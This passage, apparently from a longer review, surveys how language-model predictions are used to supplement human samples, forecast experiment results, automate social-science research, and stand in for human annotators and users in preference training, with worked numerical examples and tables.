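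The predictions must also be independent of the human answers used to correct them. A researcher who fine-tunes the model on the 1,000 answers, or keeps rewriting the prompt until the predictions fit them, will find a misleadingly small error in that sample. This requirement is weaker than the no-leakage condition of Ludwig and colleagues, since it allows the model's training data to include reports of other vaccination surveys.

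Finally, the human sample must be large enough to estimate the bias well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* raises the concern that a researcher with enough participants to do that may already have enough to answer the original question. The extra work is easiest to justify when participants are expensive and a small gain in precision matters a lot, as in some health research.

### Mixed samples in experiments

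Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, built on the correction with a power analysis for planning studies. Researchers can use it to divide a budget between human participants and predictions, which are cheaper but less informative. When they added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the effective sample size was at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies an r of about 0.35. In two large social surveys, Krsteski and colleagues started with 100 human answers and increased the effective sample size by at most 14%.

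An experiment compares two conditions, so the researcher has to correct the average in each. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive estimators for this that stay unbiased even in small samples if the design meets certain requirements, including random sampling and random assignment to the treatment among both real and simulated participants. Some use a separate weight for each condition, in case the model predicts one better than the other. To keep the weights from fitting noise, the software estimates them on one half of the human data and applies them to the other half.

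Other versions put every simulated participant through both conditions. If the model predicts that a participant would be willing to be vaccinated without the message, it will usually predict the same with the message, and the variation that the two predictions share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the two predictions correlate at 0.5, the simulated data add half as much noise variance as the same number of predictions split between separate groups.

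The guide to the accompanying software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, works through an example with a budget of $5,000, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people pays for 1,000 participants and gives a standard error of 0.060. With 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, the standard error falls to 0.043, which would take about 1,900 people to achieve without simulated data.

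Those data are invented, and the predictions in them correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. At r = 0.2, the 970 people would be equivalent to at most 1,010, a gain of ten over spending the whole budget on people. Moving part of a budget from people to predictions helps only if r² is larger than the share moved. For the 3% in this example, r has to exceed 0.17.

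Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, show that a researcher can get this gain without simulating any extra participants. The model predicts the answers of the people actually in the experiment, and the researcher adds these predictions to an ordinary regression, as one would add age or income. If the people in the message group happen to be slightly more willing to begin with, the regression uses the predictions to remove part of that difference from the estimated effect. The regression also estimates how much weight to give the predictions, so useless ones get a weight near zero and barely change the result. For the effect among the people in the experiment, the estimate's variance is again multiplied by 1 − r².

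They tried this on four experiments, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the predictions in at least the first three. The last column shows the results of adjusting for ordinary data about the participants instead of the predictions.

| Experiment | Participants | r | Variance reduction, model's predictions | Variance reduction, participant data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default option for organ donation | 600 | 0.13 | 2.1% | 4% |
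| Default option for green energy | 600 | 0.37 | 13.7% | 14% |
| Marketing email | 42,613 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Search ranking on a website | 5,000 | not reported | 1.3% | 15.5% |

In the green energy experiment, using the predictions helped about as much as adding 95 participants. But ordinary data did at least as well in every case, and in the search experiment, each user's past activity on the same measure did far better on its own. For the first two experiments, GPT-5.4 had chosen which ten of the participants' earlier scores to use, so the model was at least as useful for selecting data as for predicting answers. Arbour and colleagues call the gains "real if modest" and recommend making the adjustment routinely because it costs so little.

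Less careful methods made the estimates worse on the same data. Giving the predictions full weight raised the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. The worst method compared each person's real answer with the answer the model predicted for that person in the other condition. The green energy default raised people's uptake by about 25 percentage points, but this method estimated a fall of 20 points.

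### Measuring a model's knowledge in human data

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose another way to express a model's value as a number of people. They ask how much data a conventional algorithm would need in order to predict as well as the language model does with none. If e_N is the algorithm's expected error after training on N people, the equivalent sample size is

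N* = the smallest N for which e_N ≤ the language model's error.

GPT-4 predicted four outcomes for people in the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, using a description of each person that included job, education, family and health. The data came out in October 2024, well after the model's stated cutoff of April 2023. The competing algorithms were a random forest and a regression that drops unhelpful variables. The table gives lower bounds at 95% confidence, so the true values may be higher.

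| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Worth at least, against regression | Worth at least, against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | 676 people | 590 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | RMSE of 12.50 | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 had a slightly lower error rate when predicting smoking than when predicting home ownership, but its smoking predictions had no demonstrable value. Most Americans don't smoke, so an algorithm can achieve a low error rate by nearly always predicting that a person is a non-smoker. Unlike raw accuracy, the measure accounts for this.

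"Worth 600 people" means that a researcher would need about 600 examples to build a model that could match GPT-4 at predicting whether particular people own their homes. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 could replace a survey of 600 people. A model could be very useful for such predictions and still give a biased estimate of the national ownership rate, and the number from Huang and colleagues would reflect that bias. Both numbers depend on the prompt, and the figure of 600 also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison.

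Gao, Han and Liang extend the measure to treatment effects, though they don't apply it to an experiment. Nobody observes an individual's effect. In an experiment with equal chances of treatment and control, they would therefore replace each person's outcome Y with 2Y if treated and −2Y if not. For people with the same profile, the average of these new values equals the average effect, so the model and the algorithm can both try to predict them. Because the new values are very noisy, a precise estimate would take a large experiment.

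### How far the researcher's choices move the result

All these numbers describe one model with one prompt. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) lists seven kinds of decision behind a silicon sample, including the model, its temperature, the details in the profile, and whether it sees the questions together or one at a time. With only two options for each, there would be 128 ways to run the same study.

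Cummins varied four of these decisions, combining nine models, several settings of temperature or reasoning effort, three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions into 252 configurations. Each configuration simulated the same 85 people answering two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. Among the real people, the two scores correlated at 0.26. Across the configurations that gave usable results, the correlation ran from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher could therefore have reported a strong positive relationship, a clear negative one or none, using a method they could defend.

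Small changes to the configuration greatly changed the estimated correlation. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 with full profiles, one question at a time and a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the estimate to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. A researcher also couldn't find a good configuration by checking how well each one ranked people on the first questionnaire, because those that ranked people better tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation.

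The human correlation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the 85 people in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulated correlations typically differed from the correlation in one half by 0.26. By that standard, a typical configuration did about as well as another 40 people. But random error doesn't explain the spread between configurations. It is only about 0.1 for a correlation from 85 people, and the configurations with a temperature of zero covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78.

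In a second study, Cummins repeated the third study of Argyle and colleagues with 66 alternative configurations. That study compared the relationships between traits and opinions in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84, so the choice of configuration could make the method look like a failure or an impressive success.

Pre-registration can stop a researcher from running many versions and reporting the most convenient one. The plan would have to specify the exact model, prompt, settings and profile, and how refusals will be handled. But pre-registration can't ensure that the chosen configuration is a good one. Someone who had pre-registered the wrong choice here would have reported −0.40 in good faith.

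Human data can show whether a configuration is good, as long as the researcher chooses it on one part of the data and tests it on another. In 99.7% of the random splits of people into two halves, at least one configuration came closer to the correlation in one half than the other half did, although on average only 45% of configurations did. With so many candidates, at least one will almost certainly score well on the data used to choose it, so that score is weak evidence that the configuration is good.

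*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a stricter procedure by Manning and Horton. They define the full set of tasks they want to cover, such as every combination of the number of players and the money at stake in a game, and draw tasks from it at random. They use some of these tasks to choose the prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. As with Ludwig and colleagues' random sample from a known collection, the measured accuracy holds only for the set they defined.

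Prediction-powered inference makes the choice of configuration matter much less. The estimate starts from the human average, and the configuration affects only the adjustment for sampling error. With the best weight, that adjustment is typically r times the standard error of the human average, or a fifth of a standard error at r = 0.2. A researcher could still try many configurations and keep the estimate they prefer. They would gain far less by doing this, but they should fix the plan in advance here too.

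## What prediction can do for automated research

A model that adds only a few per cent to the precision of a finished survey can be much more useful if it helps researchers decide which experiments to run. In their *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use a model's predictions and what risks they saw. They also used their archives to test three applications: pilot testing, choosing interventions, and identifying published effects that need replication. They conclude that language models can support experiments on people if researchers use them responsibly.

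These uses depend on different properties of a forecast. GPT-4's simulated effects in the survey archive were about twice the real ones, so the table's last column shows what happens if a model doubles every effect.

| Use | What the forecast must get right | If the model doubles every effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing interventions to test | Ranking | No harm |
| Screening hypotheses | Size and uncertainty | Trivial effects look worth testing |
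| Setting sample sizes | Size and uncertainty | The study has a quarter of the people it needs |
| Flagging findings to replicate | Size and uncertainty | Inflated findings look normal |

### Choosing interventions to test

Suppose the health agency has 30 messages about vaccination and can afford to test three. The true effects average 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2, and the model's forecasts have random errors with an SD of 3. The correlation between forecasts and true effects is then 0.55, as in the earlier example of similar interventions. If effects and errors are normally distributed, the expected true effect of the model's favourite message is

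average effect + r × SD of the effects × E,

where E is the number of SDs by which the best of the candidates typically exceeds the average. For 30 candidates, E is 2.04.

A message chosen at random has an expected effect of 4 points, compared with 6.3 for the one the model ranks first and about 8.1 for the best of the 30. If the agency tests the model's top three accurately and keeps the best, it can expect about 7.3 points, compared with 5.7 if it tests three chosen at random. Even a mediocre forecaster is therefore quite useful for choosing messages, as long as people can overrule it at the end. The gain is smaller in field experiments, where GPT-4's correlations were lower.

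Hewitt and colleagues offer a public demo that forecasts treatment effects on American adults. The demo runs on GPT-4o-mini to save money, so the accuracy they measured for GPT-4 may not apply. Bickley points out that forecasts like these could also help someone choose the most damaging of several harmful messages, even if the model refuses to write them.

### Screening hypotheses

Screening usually comes earlier, when a researcher has many ideas and wants to drop those that don't deserve an experiment. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe simulation's results so far as limited, but argue that simulation is already good enough for exploratory work such as pilot experiments.

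Researchers run pilots partly to find out which ideas don't work, and simulated participants are bad at showing this. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 produced a significant effect nearly as often when people had shown none as when they had shown one. This matters more for new ideas than for published ones, because more of the new ones are wrong. If only 20 of 100 hypotheses are true, a simulation with the same error rates would support about 73, of which 58 would be false.

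Direct forecasts with a range are more suitable. Suppose a message is worth its cost only if it raises willingness to get vaccinated by at least 5 points. If a model forecasts 3 points for one message, with a range from −1 to 7 between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the chance of reaching 5 is about 26%, assuming a normal distribution. For another message with the same best estimate but a range from 1 to 5, the chance is 10%. The agency might reasonably test the first message and drop the second, although the forecast effect is the same for both.

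### Setting sample sizes

Stanford University (2025) lists estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulation. If simulated answers vary less than people's answers do, the planned sample can be far too small, so researchers should at least take the spread of answers from human data.

Uncertainty about the size of the effect also matters. With a forecast of 0.2 SD, the standard formula gives 392 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose the true effect is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 SD. The chances of detecting it are then 29%, 80% and 99%, which average 69%. Raising the average to 80% would take about 665 people per group. A forecast that is right on average can therefore lead to a study that is much too small, because an effect 0.1 SD smaller than forecast lowers the chance of detection by more than an effect 0.1 SD larger raises it.

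The forecasts in Vivalt's study of 2026 papers were accurate enough to help, but small effects remain difficult to plan for. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, partly because the measured results were noisy. If a planner expects an effect of 0.15 SD and the true effect is 0.10 SD, the study will have 44% of the participants it needs and only a 46% chance of detecting the effect.

### Flagging findings to replicate

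A forecast can also cast doubt on a published result. If a paper reports that a message raised vaccination by 12 points and the model's forecast range was −1 to 7, someone should probably repeat the study. If the range was −6 to 12, the result is less surprising. A researcher who chooses studies to repeat only by the gap between forecast and finding, and ignores the width of the range, will end up choosing the kinds of studies the model predicts worst.

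In 2019, simple statistical models could already often predict whether a finding would replicate. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained such models on four large replication projects in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019). The models' predictions were correct 70% of the time, about as often as those of prediction markets among scientists. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, the models rated the first as more likely to replicate 77% of the time. In a pre-registered test on new replications, 71% of the predictions were correct. The models were less accurate at predicting the size of the replicated effect relative to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between predicted and actual values.

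Suppose half of 100 findings are false and a team can repeat 20 of them. If it chooses at random, about 10 of the 20 will fail. If it chooses the 20 ranked most likely to be false, using a ranking as accurate as that of those statistical models, 16 or 17 will fail, assuming the scores of true and false findings follow normal curves of equal width. A language model has to do better than that to justify the extra trouble.

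Contamination does more damage here than in the other uses. A model that has read a false finding and its press coverage may confidently forecast the same result, so the finding looks reliable because it is well known. Forecasts for this purpose should come from a model whose training ended before the finding became public.

### An automated loop without people

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) combines several of these steps in a system that uses GPT-4 to propose hypotheses and play the participants. The researcher only has to describe a situation. For two people bargaining over a mug, GPT-4 chose an outcome (whether they reach a deal) and three possible causes: the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug.

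The system wrote these down as a structural causal model, a set of equations stating which variables influence which. The equations determined most of the experiment. Each cause had to vary, so the system created buyers with different budgets, and sellers with different minimum prices and degrees of attachment. Each pair talked for up to 20 turns. The system then asked whether they had made a deal and estimated how much each cause affected the outcome. Because the equations fixed the analysis before the experiment began, they served as a pre-registration.

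Deals over the mug were more likely when the seller was less attached to it. In a simulated bail hearing, remorse lowered the defendant's bail and a criminal record raised it, while the number of cases the judge had already heard made no difference. Manning and colleagues picked the hypotheses themselves for the other two experiments, a job interview and an auction. The four experiments took about five hours and cost just over $1,000.

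They then checked whether the simulations were necessary by asking GPT-4 to predict their results. It got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times too large, or 5.3 times excluding the worst prediction. The auction allowed a closer comparison because three bidders with known budgets competed for a piece of art, and economic theory implies that the price should end at the second-highest budget.

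| Prediction of the final price | RMSE |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, from a description of the auction | $93 |
| GPT-4, also given an equation fitted to the other auctions | $39 |
| The fitted equation alone | $27 |
| Economic theory | $11 |

GPT-4 was much more accurate when it had the fitted equation, but the equation alone would have been even more accurate.

Manning and colleagues conclude that simulation elicits knowledge from the model that direct questions can't. But the auction requires little knowledge of people. A simulated bidder that has a maximum budget and follows instructions will stop at that budget, and the rules then determine the price. No real bidders took part, so the study didn't test whether people would bid past their budgets.

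#### What such a loop cannot find out

Each simulated experiment gives more information about the effect in the simulation, but none about how far that effect differs from the effect in people. If real judges set higher bail after a long day of hearings but simulated judges don't, the loop will still find that caseload makes no difference. More runs will only narrow the interval around that wrong answer. The loop also can't detect changes in people's behaviour since the model's training ended.

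Letting the system choose its own next experiment could make this worse. Manning and colleagues had not automated that step, but an obvious rule would be to follow up the largest predicted effects. Those tend to be the ones the model exaggerates most, so the system would keep choosing experiments based on its own errors. In the example of the 30 messages, the forecasts are right on average, yet the message with the highest forecast has an expected forecast of 11.4 points and an expected true effect of 6.3.

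Simulation can still serve as what Manning and colleagues call a dress rehearsal. A simulated run can reveal a confusing instruction, a question that everyone answers the same way or an error in the analysis code before any participants are paid. Manning and colleagues also hope that findings from simulations will sometimes hold for people, though they acknowledge that getting from one to the other is a fundamental jump. Researchers would have to run a sample of the simulated experiments on people to learn how often the findings hold, including some experiments that showed no effect in simulation.

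### Prediction outside behavioural science

Researchers have also tested models' predictions in other fields. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that pairs a real neuroscience abstract with a copy whose result has been changed. Models picked the real abstract 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. This was an early sign that models could predict results better than specialists, but choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting from a plan. Both abstracts reveal what the researchers measured, and the changed result may fit badly with the rest of the text.

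#### Machine-learning experiments

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, set a harder task. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to be plausible ideas that would make it worse. Five models then predicted each new score from the existing code, its score and the exact change.

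Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.70), and got the direction right for 82% of the changes. By the formula used for the 30 messages, choosing the idea it ranked highest among many would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36% for the weakest model, Kimi K3. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one to 0.02 on another, so a model's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

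Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of the changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in the survey archive. Their evidence is the slope of a line that predicts the forecast from the actual change, which was 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But any imperfect forecaster who sensibly stays close to the average will have a slope below 1 on that test. The ideal slope is equal to R², or 0.49 here. A user needs the line in the other direction, from forecast to result, and its slope follows from the published figures:

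0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80.

Someone using these forecasts should therefore multiply them by about 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models. Vivalt's figures of 0.86 to 0.90 came from direct forecasts in economics, so recent models' forecasts seem to need modest shrinking in both fields.

#### Judging ideas

Machine-learning researchers can score an idea as soon as the code has run, but social scientists usually can't tell so quickly whether an idea was worth pursuing. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used publication records as a substitute. They reduced published papers to the research question and theoretical framing, without methods or results, and had models guess which of four tiers of journal had accepted each one. In management research, their best fine-tuned model was right 59.2%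 of the time. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%, and leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In psychology, the best fine-tuned model reached 85.5%.

These models learned which ideas tend to get into prestigious journals. Their predictions could help an author decide where to submit, but they don't show whether a hypothesis is true, because a prestigious journal can publish a finding that later fails to replicate. Gong and colleagues treat journal tier as a proxy for an idea's quality, not a direct measure of it. The editors' low score is weaker evidence against their judgment than it seems, because each pitch had only about three expert ratings and individual reviewers are known to disagree.

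### Why cheap checks matter

Bansal and colleagues limited each run to 15 minutes, so a model that wrongly predicts a change will help wastes at most 15 minutes, and the result can be added to its next prompt. They cite work by Wang and colleagues in which records of past experiments improved such predictions. A researcher who suspects that a result was luck can run the code again, although Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Long training runs for large language models are much more expensive, so checking predictions this way is less practical for the experiments that matter most to AI companies.

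An error about people is far harder to detect. Suppose a model forecasts a 6-point effect for a vaccination message whose true effect is 4 points. The earlier experiment with 2,000 adults has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its result could easily seem to confirm the forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point error, researchers would need about 19,600 people. At $5 per person, correcting that one forecast would cost $98,000. Pooling many experiments is a cheaper way to find out whether the model generally exaggerates effects, but it won't reveal which particular forecasts were wrong.

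Some parts of social science are easy to check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles, using the published data and code. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. In 923 cases, it also extended the original analysis. A computer can confirm that a table follows from a dataset, but not that another sample of people would produce similar data. Automation is therefore likely to move faster in analysing experiments than in finding out how people behave.

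### Whether research will follow the models

If forecasts decide which experiments get funding, researchers may drift towards questions that models handle well. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) repeats a warning, published with the anthropologist Lisa Messeri in 2024, about an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers mistake the questions a tool can address for all the questions worth asking. Crockett expects funding from technology companies to add to the pressure towards such questions, and fears scientific monocultures in which a few methods and questions dominate.

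Crockett's essay makes an argument without measuring how far this has gone, but the mechanism is plausible. Gong's models, for example, give higher ratings to ideas that resemble what good journals accepted in the past. A funder who relied on them would probably fund more ideas of that kind, and the next generation of models would learn from the resulting research. Crockett also cites a study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which found that AI tools expand individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole.

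Vivalt proposes using forecasts in nearly the opposite way, to find the questions that models are unsure about and study those. The case for this is easy to put in numbers. If s is the typical error of a forecast and e is the standard error of the experiment, the best combination of the two has a typical error of

√(s²e² / (s² + e²)).

With e at 2.2 points, an experiment on a message whose effect the model already predicts to within 1 point reduces the error only from 1 point to 0.9. If the forecast is typically off by 6 points, the same experiment reduces the error from 6 points to 2.1, so the money is better spent there. The proposal depends on models being less confident when their forecasts are likely to be further off. The forecasts in Vivalt's study suggest that recent models are, at least for registered economics experiments.

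It would miss cases where a model is confident and wrong. In Chen and colleagues' test on economics papers, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer nearly every time on 18% of the conclusions, and the consistency of its answers would not have revealed the errors. A wide range can also mean only that the plan was vague or the outcome noisy, and some results that nobody can predict aren't worth knowing.

A simple safeguard is to spend part of the budget testing an option chosen at random. An agency that tests the model's top three messages could add one drawn at random from the other 27. After 20 such projects, it would have results for 20 messages ranked below the top three, enough to estimate roughly what it loses by relying on the ranking.

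Neither the random draw nor Vivalt's proposal helps with questions that can't be framed as a treatment and a numerical outcome. A model's forecast of how much a message will raise vaccination rates can be uncertain, but it won't show that residents distrust the clinic because of something that happened there twenty years ago. For questions like that, Crockett recommends continued investment in qualitative and ethnographic research, in which researchers talk to people and watch what they do.

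## Simulated people as a source of human preferences for alignment

Most chatbots are trained on people's judgements of their answers, which is one of the main methods of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people want. Collecting these judgements is slow and expensive, so many researchers now get them from simulated people. Someone who uses a model to choose which experiment to run still tests the result on people, but AI developers can train a chatbot on simulated judgements without ever doing so. If simulated people agree with one another more than real people do, this training can make the chatbot give a modest majority's view almost every time.

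### How preference training works

In preference training, a chatbot writes two answers to the same request, such as recommending coffee or tea to someone who wants a drink, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores should predict which answer people will choose. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a popular shortcut that has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model.

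Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which

share choosing A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The gap between the scores is therefore the log odds of the preference:

r_A − r_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B).

If 60% of people prefer the coffee answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is 0.41. If simulated annotators are so alike that they choose that answer 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is 2.94.

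A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would recommend coffee every time, even if just 51% of people preferred it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. Developers therefore add a penalty, of weight β, for departing from the starting model. The earlier formula for preference tuning then reads

trained odds = starting odds × e^(gap/β).

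| Starting odds | Penalty weight β | Trained on people (60% choose coffee) | Trained on simulated annotators (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 57 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 361 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.1 | 58 to 1 | about 6 trillion to 1 |

In the first row, the chatbot trained on human choices still recommends tea 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on simulated choices. The other rows show that human feedback doesn't guarantee a fair balance either, because training exaggerates the majority view if the chatbot starts out lopsided or the penalty is weak, even when the reward model describes people perfectly.

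Models seem to normally favour one answer heavily before preference training. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, write two answers to the same prompt, one of them usually had nearly all the probability. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the trained model's odds should match those in the preference data. This reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for another small model. The new term would not help with simulated annotators, because it would reproduce their odds of 19 to 1.

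### Simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models in place of crowdworkers to choose between pairs of answers. A thousand simulated judgements cost about $12, compared with $300 for human ones. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The team also trained chatbots by several methods, once on simulated choices and once on human ones. The systems ranked almost identically in the two sets of results, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the systems the team trained.

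An annotator can agree with people often and still fail to preserve their disagreements. If 60% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An annotator that always picks the first answer will agree with a random person 60% of the time, so it scores higher than a real person even though it never expresses the minority view. *TaP* (2025) found this kind of uniformity among language models. On 300 pairs of answers, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while people did so nearly 80% of the time.

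Dubois and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4's judgements varied less than people's. A human judgement differed from the majority of three other human judgements 35% of the time, while the equivalent rate for GPT-4 with a single prompt was only 10%. They therefore created 13 annotators from different models and prompts, and for training they also reversed a quarter of the choices at random, which raised the rate to 43%.

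The extra variety mattered because reward models are imperfect. When the team trained chatbots on human choices to get higher and higher reward scores, people eventually began to like the answers less. The varied annotators reproduced this decline but the single GPT-4 annotator did not, so a developer relying on it would have trained for too long.

Yet the more realistic simulation was worse for training a chatbot that people would use. The table shows how often people preferred each chatbot's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

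| Source of the preferences | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 varied annotators with random reversals | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Consistent judgements evidently help when one answer is clearer or more complete than the other, but they do harm when people want different things. Randomly reversing some of them can't repair that harm. In the drinks example, reversing a quarter of the simulated choices would lower coffee's share from 95% to 72.5%, but it would do the same on a question where 95% of people really do agree.

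### Whose judgements they reproduce

A simulated annotator also has to represent some group of people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys with those of 60 American demographic groups. Preference tuning had moved some of the models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 or over. OpenAI had reported that hardly any of its annotators were that old, which may partly explain the poor match with older people, though the survey data can't establish this.

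Santurkar and colleagues then had the models answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group they were given, but by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. The researchers also warned against treating a perfect match as the goal, since a model that matched some groups exactly would repeat their racist views.

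#### Judging as a member of a group

A larger test of such profiles used ratings of texts instead of survey answers. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 real annotators who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. Each model rated every text once with no profile and again with a profile giving one or two traits, such as "Black" or "woman". The study measured how far each model's probability distribution over the five ratings was from the ratings of real people with those traits.

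Without a profile, the models came closest to white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile brought the base models, which have no chatbot training, closer to every group on average. It brought the chat models closer to white people and men but further from women and from Asian and Black annotators. Among single traits, the match worsened most for Black annotators on offensiveness, where the profile moved the predicted ratings about 0.3 of a step further from the real ones. It worsened even more for Black women. Bigger models did not respond to profiles any better.

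The chat models seem to have applied a stereotype about who takes offence. Ratings in the next table run from 0 to 1, and a faithful model would have the same number in both columns.

| Group and task | Real difference from the average rating | Shift that the profile caused in chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
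| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the models predicted that they would be more sensitive. On politeness, adding a profile moved the predicted ratings for Asian annotators in the wrong direction. Each text had only about six ratings in total, so the data for any one group are noisy. But Occhipinti and colleagues compared the predictions with and without a profile against the same ratings, and the pattern held when they looked only at the most common rating.

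Simulations are not always least accurate for minority groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that on opinion surveys, simulated Black respondents matched real ones most closely and simulated white respondents least closely. Questions about offensiveness may elicit stereotypes that most survey questions don't. A developer therefore can't assume that errors measured on one task will carry over to another.

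#### Estimating a group's verdict

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for simulated judgements by asking models a different question. The models forecast directly what percentage of a group, such as women or non-binary people, would find a comment toxic, instead of answering as a member of that group. The researchers asked at least 50 members of each group whether they personally found each of 120 online comments toxic. Other people also estimated the percentages.

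One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct answers from members of the group. It was also more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. This accuracy is still low in absolute terms, because the average of four direct answers is typically off by 25 points for a comment that divides a group evenly. But it is an improvement for the many projects that can afford only one or two annotators per comment.

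The advantage shrank for smaller groups. On a second dataset, in which more than a hundred people had rated each conversation for safety, the models' errors grew as groups were defined more narrowly and were generally larger for less common groups. People also did better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, because the model shifted from estimating what the group would say towards applying its own definition of toxicity.

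Using estimated percentages could avoid much of the damage in the drinks example. A developer could train the reward model on the estimated share itself, so that an estimate of 60% gives the correct gap of 0.41. Even an estimate of 80%, which is 20 points too high, gives trained odds of 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Neither study compared the two methods on the same texts, so it is unknown how much better percentages would work in practice.

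### Simulated users

To train a chatbot on whole conversations, a developer needs someone or something to play the user, and usually instructs a second language model to do it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this produces an assistant that people prefer. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a model instructed to role-play, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Each copy of the assistant learned from scores that other language models gave its conversations.

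Afterwards, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The middle columns of the table give the language models' scores out of 100.

| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing user | Score with a fine-tuned user new to all the assistants | People prefer it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
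| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

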